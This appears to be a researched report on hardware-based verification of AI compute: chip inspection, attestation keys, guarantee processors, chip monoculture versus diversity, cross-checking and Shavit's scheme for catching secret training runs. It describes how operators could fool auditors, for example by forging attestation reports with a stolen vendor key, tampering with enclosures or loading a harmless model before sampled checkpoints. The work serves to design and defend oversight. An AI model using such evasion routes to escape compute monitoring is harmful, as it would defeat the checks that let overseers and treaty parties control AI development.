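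The auditor's costs then rise with the number of architectures, not the number of chips. An auditor needs one small reference cluster for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and the same cluster would do for 200,000. If the operator adds a few hundred TPUs, the auditor needs a second cluster, a new set of honest runs for calibration and another software library to keep consistent with the operator's. The auditor may not be able to buy the TPUs, and Badash and colleagues' emulator doesn't cover them. Until an emulator does, the auditor would have to rent TPUs from Google or check the work on a GPU with a wider tolerance.

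## Can outsiders inspect the chip itself?

Outsiders can examine parts of a chip, but they generally can't establish that a whole AI accelerator is built as its maker says. This weakens every check that relies on a signed report from the chip, including one an auditor would use to identify which chip produced an answer. The main proposed workaround is to leave the accelerator closed and put a small security component with a public design inside or beside it. Such components exist, and laptops containing one have been on sale since March 2026. Versions that would supervise an accelerator's work still need research.

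### What would an inspector have to check?

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's design contains no backdoor or serious flaw, the factory built that design, the firmware does what its maker claims, and only the chip can use its secret key. If someone has stolen the key, the attestation can't be trusted, however closely an auditor studies the circuits.

The design of a digital chip starts as source code, which engineers convert into a layout for the factory. For most AI chips, both the code and the layout are trade secrets. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) is an attempt by outsiders to reconstruct how Nvidia's protections work without either. It relies on scattered sources and its own experiments, and fills the remaining gaps with what it calls "well-reasoned speculations".

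A vendor can instead show its design to a chosen reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. This is probably the quickest way to examine a closed chip, and the reviewer may find mistakes or choices that the vendor can't justify. But everyone else has to take the reviewer's word, and the reviewer has to trust that the factory used the same files. Gloria Z similarly argues that letting an auditor into a vendor's manufacturing process only moves the trust from the vendor to the auditor. A national regulator might accept this arrangement, but rival governments would each want their own reviewer, and a vendor may refuse to show its most valuable secrets to a foreign one.

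Publishing the chip's design lets anyone review it, but reviewers can still miss a subtle weakness. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that designers justify each choice in detail to experts from the other side, which would make a planted weakness harder to explain away.

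Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification in every case, including cases that no tester would think of. For example, a proof might show that no sequence of instructions lets ordinary software read the secret key. It doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as a key that leaks through the chip's power consumption. Proofs also become harder as designs grow, because a circuit with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on small processors inside its GPUs. But outsiders can't repeat the proof without the source code.

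Testing is easier to apply to a large design. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, goes through more than 40,000 tests every night. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the tests cover over 90% of its code and functions. Tests are good at showing that a feature works but poor at finding something hidden. Suppose a backdoor opens only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. If each of the 40,000 tests tried a million random numbers a night, finding the right one would take more than a million years on average. If the backdoor were in the source code, the coverage figures might reveal lines that no test had reached, but they wouldn't reveal a circuit added at the factory, because it wouldn't appear in the source code.

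Laboratories also attack finished chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, opened OpenTitan chips by etching and milling, measured whether they leaked secret keys, and used lasers to cause errors at chosen moments. Such errors matter because a well-timed voltage glitch can make a chip accept firmware with no valid signature, as Petrie and Aarne explain. The evaluation isn't fully independent, because Fraunhofer worked with Google and with lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan and lists the institute as an official testing partner, but other laboratories can repeat it with the same public test software. The evaluation measures resistance to attack, and the institute doesn't report comparing the chip with its design files.

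That comparison requires taking sampled chips apart and imaging their layers. This gives the most direct evidence about what the factory made, but the auditor needs a layout to compare the images with. An auditor who buys an Nvidia GPU doesn't have its layout and can only compare it with other GPUs. Doing so could expose one chip that differs from the rest, but not a backdoor that they all share.

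If someone has altered only some of the chips, the auditor also needs enough samples. The formula for catching altered answers applies again, with an extra term because imaging may miss an alteration:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

Here *f* is the share of altered chips, *d* is the chance that imaging reveals the alteration, and *n* is the number of samples. If every chip has the extra circuit and imaging always reveals it, one sample is enough. If one chip in a thousand has it and imaging reveals it half the time (an assumed rate), the auditor needs about 6,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $37,000 for an Nvidia B200, destroying that many chips would cost about $220 million. Imaging is therefore a practical way to check for a change made to every chip, but it is expensive if only a few are altered.

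The auditor must review the firmware separately and repeat that review after each update. On a closed chip, an outsider may not be able to read the firmware. OpenTitan's ownership transfer feature lets the chip's owner control firmware updates instead of its designer. This helps a company that doesn't want to depend on its supplier, but under a treaty the auditor is checking the owner, and so would want a say in which firmware the chip accepts.

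### Who can vouch for a false report?

Even if the auditor has confirmed everything about the circuits and the firmware, someone who controls the vendor's certifying key can forge a report without using the chip. On an ordinary computer, the forger creates a new pair of keys and uses the vendor's key to sign a certificate stating that they belong to a genuine GPU. The forger then writes a report listing the approved software and signs it with the new private key. Every signature is valid, so the auditor accepts the report, even though the real GPU may be running something else. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the most difficult part of the hardware to accept.

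A thief who extracts the key from one chip can impersonate only that chip, and the auditor can stop accepting its reports once the theft is known. But Nvidia holds the key that certifies its GPUs, and anyone with that key can certify any number of chips that don't exist. Even if the vendor is honest, a government might order it to help or a spy might steal the key.

Spreading the keys over several parties helps only if the auditor requires more than one signature. Suppose, for illustration, that each key-holder has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt or careless. If the auditor accepts a certificate from either of two key-holders, the chance that somebody can forge one rises to nearly 10%. If the auditor requires both signatures, the chance falls to 0.25%, but one lost key or uncooperative party can stop all certification. If the auditor requires any two of three, the chance is about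 0.7% and one signature can be missing. The benefit would be smaller if the key-holders were companies under the same government, since that government could give them all the same order.

Petrie and Aarne propose a related safeguard. Each party that monitors the factory would publish its own list of the public keys of the chips it saw being made. Anyone could then compare the lists and spot a certificate for a chip that was never made, because its key would appear on at most one list. This requires several parties to have people in the factory, which a treaty might secure but an ordinary customer couldn't.

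The industry is also working on giving chips more than one identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group, describes a specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates, independent of the vendor's. The chip creates a new key and proves that the key belongs to its existing identity. An auditor could install a certificate the same way during a visit, with the chip in sight. Someone who later stole the vendor's key could not impersonate that chip to that auditor. Remote installation would be less secure, because the auditor would still depend on the vendor's original certificate to know that the chip was real.

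Another method, the physically unclonable function (PUF), derives the key from tiny irregularities in each chip instead of storing it, so the factory doesn't have to generate and install a secret. But somebody still has to record which public key belongs to which chip. Petrie and Aarne also warn that whenever the chip uses the secret, it passes through ordinary wires and registers, where an attacker with a probe might read it.

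### Does a dominant design help the inspector?

A single widely sold design takes less work to inspect than several designs. The number of samples in the imaging calculation depends on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the size of a large fleet, so 6,000 samples are enough for either one million or five million GPUs. If five designers supplied those chips, the auditor would need five design reviews and up to 30,000 samples for the same confidence in each designer's chips. Because the design is widely sold, the auditor can also buy GPUs through ordinary dealers, which makes it hard for the vendor to supply specially prepared ones. Some samples should still come from the data centre itself, in case someone tampered only with the chips delivered there.

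A customer can test a rented chip by running programs on it, but can't dissolve its packaging to examine the circuits. If a company only rents out the chips it designs, independent laboratories may never get one to inspect. Google now sells some TPUs, but so far only to very large companies.

Another disadvantage of in-house chips is that the company under inspection may also be the one that certifies them. Nvidia certifies the GPUs that Microsoft runs, so a false report about them would probably require both companies to cooperate or someone to steal a key. When Google runs its own TPUs, it may be the designer, key-holder and operator, in which case an auditor who suspects Google has no separate vendor to rely on.

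However, a dominant vendor has little commercial reason to publish its chip designs. Nvidia's customers already buy its closed chips in enormous numbers, and publishing the designs would help its rivals. Samples are easy to get, but they are much less useful to an auditor who has no layout to compare them with.

The buyers, who are also few and large, could press chipmakers to open at least part of the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, after conversations with engineers at a 2022 industry meeting, that Microsoft and Google would require an open-source root of trust in the computing, networking and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centres. Dark Reading reports that Google was working with suppliers of CPUs, GPUs and other chips to include one. Such buyers have more leverage over Nvidia than an auditor does, but they are asking for a small open component, and the rest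 of the accelerator would stay closed.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Both of the leading open designs are roots of trust. OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip on a computer's circuit board that checks what the machine loads at startup. Google and its partners have developed it over about seven years, and the chipmaker Nuvoton produces the version in Chromebooks now on sale. In March 2026, Google expected to start using it in its data centres later that year. Anyone may buy the chip or have the design manufactured, so an auditor isn't tied to one supplier. According to lowRISC, Realtek has joined the project to develop separate root-of-trust chips too.

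Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a designer builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller. It reuses some work from OpenTitan, and its specification, circuit code and firmware are public. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, says the block covers about a quarter of a square millimetre, which would be about 0.03% of a large AI processor of roughly 800 square millimetres. CHIPS Alliance also says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. These commitments are weaker evidence than a chip that an auditor can buy and test.

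If several designers used the same block, an auditor could review it once and apply most of the result to all of them. This would give a data centre with mixed chips much of the advantage that a single dominant design has now. The auditor would still have to check that each product's copy matched the public design and controlled startup, because each designer would connect the block in its own way and chipmakers are free to modify it.

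Caliptra can improve the evidence about what an accelerator loaded, but it doesn't monitor the accelerator's work. It records the firmware and creates the chip's identity in under 200 milliseconds, then its processor sits idle until another part of the chip makes a request.

A small group may still control an open design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) states that anyone can contribute, but that a committee of the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. A change therefore needs the support of three companies, and any two can block it. Outsiders can inspect the design and make their own version, but they can't force the founders to build that version into a GPU.

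### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes the flexHEG, an open component that does monitor the AI chip. An open-source guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the rest of the data centre, and a secure enclosure would surround the chip and the processor. The processor would read the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip, check them against a rule, and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a given amount of computing". The developer wouldn't have to reveal the model or its training data.

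Petrie and Aarne's preferred version puts the guarantee processor on the only path into and out of the accelerator. An auditor could then treat the accelerator as a black box, without needing to understand Nvidia's or Google's circuits in detail. The processor could encrypt data leaving the enclosure and choose which other enclosures receive the key, allowing it to identify the accelerators that were working together. It could also repeat a small part of the calculation. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the chip's work at any time.

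The enclosure protects both parts from the building's owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether somebody has opened it, which Petrie and Aarne consider enough for verifying past work. A tamper-responsive one also reacts to tampering. For example, it might run a current through a fine mesh in its walls, and if the mesh breaks, erase the secret keys or disable the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to build the supervising part, which differ mainly in how long they take and how much help they need from the accelerator's designer.

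| What changes | Lead time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host CPU | Shortest; uses existing TEEs | Outsiders can write it | The operator can run other software instead |
| Firmware in existing parts | 2–4 years if integration is easy | No new hardware | The maker must sign it, and a closed chip is hard to audit |
| An added or replaced part, such as a network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Works beside chips from several designers | Easier to disconnect from the accelerator |
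| New silicon in the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Needs the designer's help and can't be added to old chips |

The last lead time is the sum of two estimates. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If designers began in January 2027, the change would take full effect between late 2030 and late 2034. For a similar mechanism, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

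Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they favoured the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the wider data-centre network. Amazon already fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems, which shows that a company other than the accelerator's designer can supply this part. But the card can monitor only traffic between servers unless it also reads the accelerator's memory. A skilled operator might falsify those readings, because they pass through other components before reaching the card.

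### Objections to the guarantee processor

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the design as needing research and development. One objection is that the design relies on a single processor for enforcement, which creates a single point of failure. An alternative spreads about 10,000 security blocks across the accelerator, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would be exposed, and only the accelerator's designer could add them.

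In response, Petrie and Aarne propose using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs. With three, the system could follow the majority. For two rival groups of countries, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each supply one processor and that the device lock down if the two disagree. Neither group alone could then approve a false statement, but either could shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. They expect a second processor to increase the overhead modestly, for instance from 5% to 10%.

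Ansari also objects that the published literature hasn't addressed the performance cost of passing all the accelerator's traffic through another processor. Petrie and Aarne do give a rough estimate for one part of that cost, encryption:

share of computing power = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ chip's operations per second

If encryption takes 75 operations per byte and an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, encrypting the 900 gigabytes a second that the chip can exchange with nearby GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting its slower connection to the host and the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. The estimate supports placing the guarantee processor outside the memory, but it leaves out the delay from inspecting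 traffic, so it only partly answers Ansari's objection.

Commercial products have since made the encryption less speculative. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Ansari and the flexHEG papers both note that confidential computing on GPUs didn't extend to several chips at once, and this system removes that limitation. It has the protected connections of a flexHEG but not the open supervisor, because Nvidia still controls the design.

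The enclosure is the least proven part. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating for physical security under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older device from IBM, one of the makers. An enclosure for a B200 would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, perhaps by piping liquid through its walls. Petrie and Aarne concede that a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available in 2025. Aarne and Petrie add that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than firmware or circuit logic, and suggest that rival states may need to design them together.

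Their main reply is that a cheater would have to open many enclosures without being noticed. Suppose an attack leaves a visible trace only 1% of the time and inspectors check every device. An operator who attacked 1,000 devices would still have a 99.996% chance of leaving at least one trace, so large-scale tampering would be very risky even with imperfect seals. The calculation fails if the attacker has found a method that never leaves a trace, because that method would work on every device of the same design.

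Repairs also give the operator an opportunity to tamper, because they require opening the enclosure around the chips. If 1% of chips fail each year, an enclosure around 72 of them has about a 52% chance of containing a failed chip within a year. Spare chips would let the system keep running with the enclosure closed. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU systems, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip interrupts the routes between its neighbours.

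The last objection is that even if inspectors can compare chips with a public layout, the factory could alter the ones it doesn't expect them to sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a reprogrammable chip (FPGA) for some of the checks. Its regular structure should make an added circuit easier to see. Users can also load differently arranged versions of the same logic, so a saboteur in the factory wouldn't know which part of the chip to attack.

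Using processors from different manufacturers would help too, and this favours a separate component over a block inside the accelerator. A block such as Caliptra is made in the same factory as the rest of the chip, which for most AI accelerators is one of TSMC's. A separate guarantee processor is small and probably doesn't need the most advanced factory, so each side could have its own made at one it trusts.

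## Is it safer to depend on one design or on several?

Whether one design or several is safer depends on what the chips have to do. Using several designs makes it less likely that one flaw will disable everything at once, and it helps most when two different chips must agree before anyone accepts a result. But if every chip holds the same secret, such as a model's weights, each extra design gives a thief another way to steal it. In practice, designs also share software, standards and mistakes, so a second design protects less than it would if its flaws were independent of the first's.

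### The 2003 argument against monoculture

A monoculture is a population of machines so alike that one flaw affects all of them. *CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), is the best-known warning about monocultures in computing. It was about Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of US consumer operating-system sales in 2002.

Geer and colleagues argued that a backup machine protects against random faults, because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw both machines share. They worried most about cascade failure, in which each captured machine attacks others. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread this way, and Slammer used a flaw for which a fix had existed for six months. They proposed using more than one kind of machine, with no operating system running on more than half the computers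 in a government or a critical industry.

Geer and colleagues also estimated that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors'. This figure is weak because it is based on a rule of thumb about code length, not a count of flaws. The argument about identical machines doesn't depend on it, and they noted that their comments would apply to any company with similar dominance.

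Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argued that common products suffer more from attacks because attackers prefer them as targets and because an infection spreads faster when the next machine it reaches is probably vulnerable too.

The first reason applies to Nvidia's chips, but the second applies less well. Geer and colleagues saw the greatest danger of cascades among home and office computers, whose owners knew little about security. They thought that advanced countries could protect a small number of valuable targets with enough money and trained staff. AI data centres are more like those targets, because a few large companies own most of them and employ specialists. The main danger is probably a flaw that a skilled attacker can use in any data centre, or that an operator can use to deceive an auditor, rather than a worm that spreads between data centres.

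### Replies to the argument

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. He pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchase, operation and maintenance, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a defect grounds one. Bradner (2004) accepted that a flaw in one of ten unrelated operating systems would threaten only about 10% of an organisation, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems. Buyers of AI chips have slightly more choice, though most of the alternatives to Nvidia have small market shares.

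Schneier (2010), one of the seven specialists, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. This is less reassuring for AI data centres, where operators deliberately configure thousands of servers in the same way. Schneier also argued that one system set up by experts can be safer than two run by less skilled staff, and that an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

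A workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to install nearly identical software on its desktop computers, examined the trade-off in more detail. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports that the answer depended on the type of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. Uniformity helps, because experts can check one standard setup carefully.
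- Technology attacks exploit errors in the design or the code. Uniformity hurts, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit one machine's confidence in another. Diversity can hurt, because a break-in at the weakest machine may open the whole network.

The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard setup and add artificial diversity, in which software randomly rearranges a program's memory on each machine. An attack that relies on a fixed memory address then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Microsoft was already adding this feature to Windows Vista, and Geer said in CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that he felt "total vindication".

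Artificial diversity could protect the drivers and server software around an AI chip, but it can't change the chip's circuits. It also has to be compatible with attestation. If the software rearranges a program's memory after measured boot has recorded the program's hash, the auditor still sees the expected hash. But compiling a different version for every server gives the auditor thousands of hashes to check.

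### The odds with one design and with two

A simple example shows when a second design helps. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw (an invented figure). With one design, there is a 10% chance that a flaw exposes the whole fleet. Now split the fleet equally between two designs whose flaws are independent:

both designs flawed: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

exactly one flawed: 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

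average share exposed: 1% × 1 + 18% × ½ = 10%

The second design hasn't changed the average share of exposed chips, but it has replaced a small chance of losing all of them with a larger chance of losing half. That is better for a hospital or a government that can manage with half its computers but not without any.

The benefit is smaller if one designer supplies more than half the capacity, as Nvidia does among the five designers in Epoch AI's count. Suppose a fleet had the same proportions, and each company's chips had an independent 10% chance of a flaw. The chance of all five failing together would be 1 in 100,000, but the chance of losing more than half the fleet would still be 10%, because a flaw in Nvidia's chips would be enough. This is why Geer and colleagues set their limit at half.

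Secrets, however, are less safe on several designs. If the same model weights are stored on two designs, a thief needs a flaw in only one, and the risk rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With three designs it is 27%, and with five it is 41%. Anthropic, which uses chips from three designers, would face the three-design case if the same version of Claude ran on all of them.

The same calculation applies to confidential computing on a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU, since each protects a different part of the machine. If a failure in either part reveals the data, using two vendors increases the risk.

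If two different chips must agree before anyone accepts a result, a wrong result gets through only when both fail, and the risk falls from 10% to 1%. Even a second chip with a 30% chance of a flaw would lower the risk to 3%. But putting secret weights on that chip as well as the better one would raise the risk of a leak from 10% to 37%, because a flaw in either chip could expose them.

All these figures are for designs that have nothing in common. Suppose instead that they share a component that has a 5% chance of failing and compromises both if it fails. The risk of a joint failure is then 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6%. The table compares the cases.

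| Outcome | One design | Two designs | One design plus the component | Two designs sharing the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exposes the whole fleet | 10% | 1% | 14.5% | 6% |
| Weights stored on every design leak | 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 23% |
| A false result passes, when all designs used must agree | 10% | 1% | 14.5% | 6% |

The second design makes a joint failure ten times less likely without the shared component, but only about 2.4 times less likely with it. A third or fourth design would hardly help, because the risk can't fall below the component's own 5%.

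### How independent are real designs?

Long before AI chips existed, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, they compared 27 versions from different programmers on a million tests each, and many failed on the same inputs. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments replicated the result, though the share of common faults varied, according to Shape of Code (2026), a blog on software engineering research.

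The effect of such shared mistakes can be written as

chance that both fail = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each design's chance of failing and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent designs to 1 for designs that always fail together. At *p* = 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint risk from 1% to 3.7%. The shared component in the table is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31.

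Chip designers, like the programmers in the experiment, may misjudge the same difficult problem. One example is LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public on 16 January 2024. GPUs have a small, fast working area called local memory. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, explains that on some GPUs a program could read data that another program had left there, even if the two belonged to different users. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that an attacker could use this to recover a language model's answers.

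The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. SecurityWeek also lists some from Imagination Technologies and reports that products from Arm, Intel and Nvidia appeared to be safe. Apple and Qualcomm began releasing patches. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw medium severity and describes a new operating mode that clears memory between programs and prevents them from running side by side.

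Four of the seven GPU vendors involved in the LeftoverLocals disclosure had made much the same mistake. If each had an independent 10% chance of making it, four or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time. LeftoverLocals is well known partly because it affected so many vendors, so this isn't a fair test of independence, but it shows that separate companies can share a flaw without sharing a design. Choosing Nvidia, the dominant vendor, would have been safer in this case, while a data centre with both Nvidia and AMD GPUs would have had the flaw in only part of its fleet.

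Other flaws affect one company but many of its products. In May 2026, Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the most serious scored 8.8 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code or steal data. The affected products ranged from GeForce gaming cards to Tesla data-centre GPUs. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an alert to research computing centres, lists three branches of the Linux driver that needed updates and also covers flaws in Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running AI models.

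Several generations of Nvidia GPUs may run the same driver, so they count as one design when a flaw is in that driver, even though the chips do arithmetic differently.

Some flaws lie in software that chips from competing companies share. In May 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warned in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) of a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user greater privileges. A later AWS bulletin (2026) covered more kernel flaws and announced updated system images for servers with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. Replacing Nvidia GPUs with Trainium wouldn't have avoided the problem if both servers ran the same vulnerable version of Linux. Rival designs may also share factories, security standards and open security components.

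Trusted execution environments have weaknesses too. Gloria Z notes that researchers have documented many attacks on their privacy protections, but she thinks the problems can be fixed.

### Does popularity make a chip safer?

Many people look for flaws in Nvidia's products. As of August 2026, the newest table in Nvidia's security acknowledgements has about 100 entries, crediting university researchers, security companies, independent researchers and at least one automated tool. Nvidia credits an outsider, Yegor Vasilenko, with finding the most serious driver flaw of May 2026, and two researchers from Seoul National University with finding another. Nvidia's own team also looks for flaws, and one entry in an earlier table credits it with finding 14.

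The length of this list doesn't show whether Nvidia's chips are safer than others. The list covers all of Nvidia's products, and it may be long because they have many flaws, because many researchers examine them or because Nvidia discloses flaws openly. Parts of even popular products may have had little scrutiny. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that many parts of the software used for machine learning had never been rigorously reviewed.

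Popularity also attracts attackers. The analyst Michael Gartenberg, quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, argued that alternatives to Windows would become targets as well if they grew more popular. What matters is therefore who finds a flaw first. If everyone searches equally well,

chance that an attacker finds it first = attackers ÷ (attackers + defenders)

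If 10 attackers and 90 defenders study a chip, and each is equally likely to be the first to find a flaw, the chance that an attacker finds it first is 10%. The chance is the same for a rarer chip with 1 attacker and 9 defenders, so popularity doesn't change the odds if both groups grow in proportion. A rare chip may even be safer for an ordinary company, because criminals gain more from studying a common one.

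A treaty reverses this advantage. The likely attacker is then a government that already owns the chips and can assign a team to study them, however rare they are. If the government has 10 people searching for a flaw and there is only one outside researcher, the government has a 91% chance of finding it first. A government planning to cheat would also have a reason to buy a chip that few outsiders had tested. In-house chips carry more of this risk because outsiders have difficulty getting them. Google and Amazon can reduce it with their own security teams, but an auditor who distrusts the designer can't rely on those teams alone.

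### Cross-checking chips from different vendors

Baker and colleagues suggest cross-checking, which means running the same job on chips from different vendors so that a backdoor in one makes the results disagree. The auditor still has to allow for harmless numerical differences between the chips.

Checking every result this way at least doubles the computing work, so an auditor would normally check only a sample. Running the whole job twice may be worthwhile when the result is important enough, such as a safety test that decides whether a company may release a model.

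When two chips disagree, the auditor knows that something is wrong but not which chip is at fault. If two independent designs each have a 10% chance of a flaw, exactly one is flawed 18% of the time and both are flawed 1% of the time, so disagreements could interrupt the work much more often than false results would get through. Adding a third independent design allows a majority vote, so the work can continue when one chip fails. However, with the same 10% chance of a flaw in each, at least two of the three would be flawed 2.8% of the time, which is worse than the 1% for two chips that must agree.

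Cross-checking detects wrong answers but not stolen data, because a chip that leaks the model's weights can still calculate every answer correctly. It can also make theft easier, because the checking machine needs a copy of the weights. In the example, adding that machine cuts the risk of accepting a false result from 10% to 1% but raises the risk of a leak from 10% to 19%. The auditor can limit the added risk by keeping the checking machine off outside networks. A thief would then need a way to reach the machine as well as a flaw in its chip.

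The choice of vendors depends on whom the auditor suspects. Two American companies are unlikely to make all the same accidental mistakes, but the US government could put pressure on both. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably can't rely only on hardware vendors based in one country. Of the five designers in Epoch AI's count, only Huawei is outside the United States. Comparing Nvidia's results with Huawei's would make secret interference by either the US or the Chinese government harder. But this comparison is more difficult than one between Nvidia and AMD, because in the tests by Wen and colleagues, Huawei's platform disagreed with Nvidia's far more often than AMD's did.

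### Evidence on shared flaws

An operator who wants to keep a data centre running, or to check its results, should benefit from a second design even if that design is somewhat less secure. An operator who mainly wants to protect a model's weights is probably better off keeping them on a single, heavily tested design. The evidence is too thin to quantify either choice. The 10% and 5% in the examples are invented, and nobody can simply read the true values from public lists of flaws.

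A useful study would test each newly found flaw on every major accelerator, including the TPU and Trainium, and publish negative as well as positive results. LeftoverLocals came close to this for one flaw, but it mostly concerned phone and computer GPUs. Researchers would also need to record whether each flaw lay in the chip, its firmware, its driver or software that several vendors use. The Air Force workshop found in 2007 that there was no principled way to measure how diverse a set of systems was. Such a study could provide a measure for AI chips, since the share of flaws that two designs have in common is a better indicator of their independence than who made them.

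## How does the mix of chips affect rules that governments enforce through hardware?

Governments can introduce hardware rules more easily when the chip supply is concentrated, because they can count chips at a few factories and ask one designer to change most of them. If the supply is mixed, anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can use chips the rules don't cover, so the rules are harder to apply to every chip. The mix matters least for location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is, and most for checks of what a chip computes.

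### Why a short supply chain attracts regulators

Only a few factories can make AI chips, unlike models and datasets, which anyone can copy. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size that efficient training chips need. Inspectors who watched those factories could learn how many chips exist and follow each one through packaging and sale. Shavit proposes an international directory that links every chip's serial number to its owner. If a chip went missing along the way, its last holder would be responsible.

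Regulators can also work through the chip's designer. If a chip accepts only firmware that its designer has signed, a government that persuades Nvidia to add a function can change chips already installed in dozens of countries. Nvidia has used firmware for its own purposes to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. It designed about 65% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, so one firmware release could in principle update most of the world's stock. But operators may refuse the update, and Shavit warned that many older chips lack the necessary security hardware.

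A government can count chips at the factory just as well if Google and AMD take half of Nvidia's sales, as long as TSMC still makes nearly all the chips. But control through firmware weakens as Nvidia loses sales, until the government reaches an arrangement with the other designers too.

### Shavit's monitoring scheme

Shavit proposed a way for governments to check that nobody is secretly training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory, and record a hash of that copy so the operator can't replace it later. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy.

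The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regularly saved copies of the weights. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the transcript that explains it. A small cluster that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine, so the inspector never sees the model. This test is the least finished part of the scheme. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of it, and Shavit left a provably secure one to future work.

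Inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of all of them. If the inspections cover the period in which the forbidden work took place, Shavit's formula reduces to the earlier one for catching altered answers, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is now the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that many to train a model, performing the second half in 30 days. Only the second half is incriminating, and it occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the developer's total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one, so *f* is about 3.6%. Inspecting 63 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of catching the developer.

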